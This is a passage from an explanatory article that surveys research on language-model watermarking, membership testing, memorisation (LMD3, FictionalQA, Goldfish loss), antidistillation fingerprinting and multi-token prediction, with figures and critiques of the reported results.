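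OpenAI announced a watermark called textGrain on 5 October. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". The company planned to watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks. Developers anywhere who use its models through its API can opt to turn the watermark on.

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector recognised about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where there is less freedom in the choice of words. The 17% in the title is a detection rate, so it isn't directly comparable with the Maryland AUC figures, but it is close to the low end of the detection rates that an AUC of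 0.85 could represent.

The Maryland group wanted a detector that anyone could run. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, points out that most people have no way to test for Claude's watermark. Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, journalists, researchers and certain other organisations, and OpenAI accepts applications to use its own from researchers and expert organisations. OpenAI says it kept its detector off the public web because it might miss watermarks or produce false positives.

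Even a correct detection doesn't show who wrote a text. Anthropic warns in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that a person may have written the original and used Claude only to proofread or translate it. Stan (2026) notes in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the AI Act exempts text a model has only proofread, but Claude marks it anyway. Yet in some cases a publisher can run an article written entirely by AI without a visible label.

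## Later research on training data and faster text generation

In the second part of his thesis, Kirchenbauer studies how to determine what a language model's training data contained and how that data affected the model.

In principle, a researcher could train the same model twice, once with a document and once without it, and compare the results. For a large model, this costs far too much to do for every document of interest. Searching the training data is also difficult, because few developers release it and text on the web is often repeated. A news story may appear on many sites with different headlines and adverts, and the same fact can appear in thousands of differently worded sentences, so it is hard to count how often it occurs in a model's training data.

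A model's output is not reliable evidence of what was in its training data either. The model may fail to reproduce a document it was trained on, and it can sometimes complete a passage that was not in the data.

### Training-data density

In LMD3, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used kernel density estimation, a standard statistical method, to test whether similar training text helps a model answer a question. A small separate model converts every training passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings end up close together. The density around a question q is then

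density(q) = (1/n) Σ K(xᵢ, q)

where x₁ to xₙ are the training passages and K is a function that shrinks towards zero as the distance between passage and question grows. The calculation uses only the training data and the question, so a researcher can do it without running the model under study.

In the first experiment, the team deliberately leaked test questions into the training data. They took 1,000 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and produced three paraphrases of each. They then trained Meta's Llama 2 7B on practice questions mixed with different combinations of paraphrases and exact copies. The model did better on the leaked questions, especially when it had seen exact copies, and a higher density reliably predicted higher accuracy.

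The second experiment used ordinary training data from Pythia 6.9B, an open model with a public training set. The team divided this set into about 3.5 billion passages of some 50 words each. That was too many to compute the full sum, so for each query they used the 1,000 nearest passages and a random sample of 10,000 others. With only the nearest passages, Pythia predicted text better where the density was higher. With the random sample, there was a weak trend in the opposite direction. The team suggests that a passage fairly close to a random selection of the data is not especially close to any particular part of it. The full formula is of little use at this scale because it gives the random part about 3.5 million times the weight of the nearest passages.

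For MMLU questions, density had no detectable relationship with how well Pythia predicted the wording of the question, and only a slight one with how well it predicted the correct answer. The abstract says density explains a "significant fraction" of the variation in perplexity, but the introduction calls the effect small. The introduction's description seems more accurate, since even a tiny effect can be statistically significant across thousands of passages.

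The authors also concluded that leaked test questions are a weaker reason to dismiss a model's scores than critics often assume, at least for models of about seven billion parameters. This may not hold for much larger models. In Kirchenbauer's next study of training data, larger models learned their training documents faster.

### FictionalQA

In LMD3, the team controlled which questions they leaked but not what Llama 2 had already learned. A model that correctly names the capital of France could have learned the answer from any of millions of pages. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at ICLR 2026, avoids this problem by using invented facts.

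They distinguish three kinds of memorisation. In verbatim memorisation, the model can reproduce a passage exactly. In factual memorisation, it can restate a fact from the passage in new words, for instance to answer a question. In stylistic memorisation, it picks up the format and typical phrasing without the content.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generated the dataset in stages:

1. It wrote 100 short premises for fictional events. To make them varied, the team put unusual words and a year in each prompt.
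2. It expanded each premise into a fact sheet of people, places and other details.
3. It used each fact sheet to write documents in five styles: news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts.
4. It wrote questions and answers about each document.
5. It tried to answer every question without the document and then with it. For the multiple-choice tests, the team kept only questions that it could not answer without the document.

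One event involves a "Ring of Silence Protocol", which its inventors first tested at Lake Ypsilon. No model could have learned this beforehand, but the documents are similar enough to ordinary web pages that a model can learn from them in the usual way.

The team then trained several sizes of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. They had also tried 50% and 100% fiction, but those models simply memorised the documents.

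To test for verbatim memorisation, the team gave a model the beginning of a document and checked whether it produced the last 50 tokens exactly. Before training, the models almost never did. After enough repetitions of the training documents, the strongest models could do this for all of them, but they still almost never could for documents the team had held back. Early in training, the models became better at predicting the held-back documents. Later they got worse at this while continuing to improve on the training documents, a sign that they had moved from learning general patterns to memorising particular texts.

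Training on the fact sheets improved the models' answers least, even though the fact sheets state the facts more plainly than any of the other documents and the models memorised them fastest. Varied retellings of the same event worked better. This may be partly due to the amount of text, because the team trained on only about 66 fact sheets and so repeated each one much more often. They did not control for this.

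In one test, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents about two-thirds of the events, then asked it four-option multiple-choice questions about every event.

| Questions about | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Events held back from training | 30.5% | 43.4% |

Accuracy rose by 13.4 points for events in the training documents and 12.9 points for events absent from the training data. With about 3,000 questions, that half-point difference could easily be chance. Training on web text alone brought no improvement, so the documents clearly helped, but very little of the gain can have come from learning facts about particular events.

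Instead, Llama had probably become better at recognising what kind of answer a question needs. For example, one held-back question was about who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon", and the options were "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". Llama first chose "tie". After training on documents about other events, it chose Thomas Bright, the only person on the list. Many of the other questions also had wrong options that a careful reader could rule out, and "Western and Eastern" appeared as an option in about a third of them.

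Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledge these flaws and describe another way of generating the options. The flaws make the questions a poor measure of factual learning, and without the held-back events, a 13-point gain would have looked like new knowledge. It also remains unclear how the results apply to commercial models, which are trained on trillions of tokens, so any one set of documents would make up far less than 5% of the training data.

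### Reducing memorisation

Kirchenbauer also worked on the Goldfish loss, a way to prevent verbatim memorisation. In normal training, the software adjusts the model according to how well it predicted every token. In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) leave a fraction of the tokens, such as one in four, out of this adjustment. The model must then guess those tokens when it tries to reproduce a passage, and after a wrong guess its text usually diverges from the original. A hash of the preceding tokens determines which ones to leave out, much as in the watermark, so the same tokens are left out for every copy of a passage. In an extreme test, the team trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 100 Wikipedia articles 100 times over. It memorised 84 of them with standard training and none with the Goldfish loss. *Democratizing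 AI* (2025) reports large reductions in memorisation in models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, and *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reproduced the effect in models of up to eight billion. The main drawback is that some models need longer training to compensate for the missing tokens. Membership tests still work almost as well on these models, so a developer could not use the method to hide what it had trained on.

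The Common Pile, which ML Anthology lists under NeurIPS 2025, deals with copyright at an earlier stage by restricting what goes into the training data.

### Watermarks as membership tests

A membership test tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. Many tests check whether the text is unusually predictable to the model, but a text can also be predictable because it is full of clichés or resembles other texts. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which most membership tests did little better than chance on large language models.

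A watermark gives the tester a known pattern to look for. In the Arize reading, Kirchenbauer said that if someone trains another model on marked text, "the watermark is sticky and shows up in the new model's generations". The new model imitates the word choices in its training data, including the slight preference for green tokens. If "flower" is green after "beautiful", for example, the model will write "beautiful flower" a little more often. Because one such preference proves nothing by itself, a tester can add up thousands of them to detect the watermark.

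The tester also knows that a model that never saw the marked text should produce green tokens at the usual rate γ, because a secret key unrelated to the model determines which tokens are green. Ordinary membership tests have no such baseline, so it is hard to know how often they are wrong.

Sander and colleagues called this effect "radioactivity" in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), they could detect it with a p-value below 1 in 100,000 even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. That result applies to fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a relatively small dataset. A single author's work would be a much smaller share of the web-scale data used in the main stage of training.

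In his thesis, Kirchenbauer argues that content creators, as well as companies that run models, could watermark selected text in advance to make membership testing more tractable. A human author has no logits to adjust, so one option is to have a language model reword the text with a watermark. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues tested this at Meta in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025). The rewording left a strong watermark in books and Wikipedia articles and largely kept their meaning. It worked poorly on code, which is harder to reword because the program still has to run correctly.

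*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) applies the idea to test questions for language models. Publishers of these tests have less to lose from letting software reword their text than novelists, who might well refuse. A publisher that watermarks its questions before release can later check whether a model has trained on them, the kind of leak that LMD3 simulated. The method cannot help with unmarked text that a developer has already collected.

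### Antidistillation Fingerprinting

A company that runs a language model may want to know whether a competitor has trained a model on its output. This practice, called distillation, is much cheaper than building a comparable model from scratch. Xu and colleagues cite a January 2025 news report that OpenAI had complained that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used its models' output "inappropriately". In their ICML slides, they point out that some developers now hide their models' reasoning to prevent distillation, which makes the models less transparent to users.

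Kirchenbauer and Goldstein worked on the paper with six researchers from Carnegie Mellon, and it appeared in the main proceedings of ICML 2026. It changes how the green-list method adjusts the logits. The original method adds the same δ to every green token, however unlikely that token is. The new one calculates a separate adjustment for each token t:

Δ_t = q_t × (g_t − L)

Both q_t and L come from a proxy, a small model that stands in for the competitor's unknown student. The proxy gives token t a probability of q_t, and L is the total probability it gives to green tokens. The term g_t is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red. The software multiplies Δ_t by a strength setting, λ, and adds the result to the teacher's logit.

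Suppose the proxy gives green tokens a total probability of 50%. A green token with a probability of 30% gets an adjustment of 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, while one with a probability of 0.1% gets only 0.0005. A red token with a probability of 40% gets −0.2. The method therefore adjusts likely tokens much more than unlikely ones.

The formula estimates how much a training step on token t would increase the student's preference for green tokens. Calculating this exactly would be far too slow because it would need a separate pass through the proxy for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers simplify the calculation by assuming, roughly, that a training step that changes one token's logit doesn't affect the others. They prove that this assumption holds exactly if training changes only the model's last layer. For normal training it is an approximation, so the evidence for the method comes mainly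 from the experiments.

To test a student, the company gives it n contexts and measures the average probability, g, that its next token is green. The chance that a student which never trained on the marked text would score at least this high is no more than

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

For example, if γ is 0.5 and the student averages 0.52, then p is about 0.018 with 5,000 contexts and about 0.0003 with 10,000. If the competitor keeps the student's probabilities private, the company can sample one token for each context and count the green ones, but this takes more queries for equally strong evidence.

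In the main experiment, a seven-billion-parameter teacher generated solutions to the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset. The team trained three-billion-parameter students on these solutions. A company would not normally know which of its outputs a competitor had used, so the team tested the students on a fresh set of the teacher's solutions. At the same level of teacher accuracy, the p-value was 0.01 with the new method and 0.09 with the original green list. The new method also gave a better balance of quality and detectability on conversation and code, including when the student and the proxy came from different model families.

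A p-value of 0.01 is a clear improvement, but it is weak grounds for accusing a competitor, since a company using that threshold could wrongly flag up to 1 in 100 innocent models. Testing more contexts or using a stronger fingerprint would help, but a stronger fingerprint lowers the teacher's accuracy. In one comparison, the teacher solved 52% of the problems with the new method and 47% with the old one at δ = 7. That setting multiplies a green token's weight by about 1,100, while the original watermark experiments mostly used δ = 2.

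Xu and colleagues expect companies to fingerprint only replies to users they suspect of distillation. A competitor's training data might then mix marked and unmarked text. The new method still performed better for most mixtures, but neither method provided much evidence when only a small share of the data was marked.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Kirchenbauer's other main project of early 2026 also trains a student model with a teacher model, but aims to make text generation faster. A standard language model runs its full network for every token, which is slow when it writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering. In *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation*, Kirchenbauer, Hans and colleagues (2026) train an existing model to produce several tokens in a single run. ICML's 2026 site lists the paper but does not specify whether it was in the main conference or a workshop.

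Predicting several words at once is difficult because neighbouring words depend on each other. In the paper's example, a model has learned from only two sentences, "The zookeeper fed the panda bamboo" and "The zookeeper fed the lion ...". After "The zookeeper fed the", the next word is equally likely to be "panda" or "lion", and the one after that is equally likely to be "bamboo" or "meat". A model that picks the two words independently will produce "panda meat" or "lion bamboo" half the time. The problem gets worse further ahead. The most likely word 100 places from now is "the", and so is the most likely word after that, so choosing each one separately would produce "the the".

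Kirchenbauer and colleagues start with two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher stays fixed and predicts one token at a time. The student proposes a block of tokens, taking its most likely choice at each position. At each position in the block, the teacher then picks the token it would put after the student's preceding tokens. Training makes the student more likely to propose the teacher's choices. For example, if the student proposes "lion bamboo", the teacher picks "meat" to follow "lion", so the student learns to propose words that fit together.

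Some text is much easier to predict than the rest, so the finished model varies the length of its blocks. It keeps tokens only while its confidence stays above a threshold, such as 90%. In one example, about the number of eggs in a month of omelettes, it produced one to seven tokens per run, averaging about three.

The team adapted two models, an eight-billion-parameter Llama and a four-billion-parameter Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained both on synthetic school mathematics problems and tested them on GSM8K:

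| | Llama: accuracy | Llama: tokens per run | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.5% | 1 | 75.4% | 1 |
| Trained, one token at a time | 66.0% | 1 | 89.1% | 1 |
| Trained, always three tokens | 53.0% | 3 | 61.6% | 3 |
| Trained, 90% confidence threshold | 64.1% | 3.3 | 83.6% | 3.1 |

The abstract reports a speedup of more than three times with an accuracy loss below 5%, compared with the trained model writing one token at a time. That is true of Llama, which lost 1.9 points. Qwen lost 5.5 points at the same threshold, but a stricter threshold of 95% reduced its loss to 2.2 points, at 2.7 tokens per run.

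The extra training also had drawbacks that don't appear in this comparison. On AIME 2025, a much harder mathematics competition, Qwen's accuracy fell from 46.7% to 23.3% even when it wrote one token at a time, and to 10% with the 90% threshold. The test is small, so these figures are rough, but the drop is large. Speedups were also smaller on less predictable text, such as summaries of news articles, where Llama averaged 2.1 tokens per run.

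The speedup figures measure tokens per run, not time. Predicting several tokens in one run takes more computation, which matters little if the chip has spare capacity but more if it is serving many users at once. Kirchenbauer told VentureBeat that standard methods are already optimal for total output across many users, and that the new approach is meant to reduce the wait for a single user. He recommended that companies train the model on prompts from their own field, since the results depend on how predictable the text is.

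The main alternative, speculative decoding, uses a small model to draft several tokens and a larger one to check them. It can preserve the larger model's output exactly, but the operator has to run two models. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that their model could instead check its own drafts, which would give a smaller speedup without the loss of accuracy.
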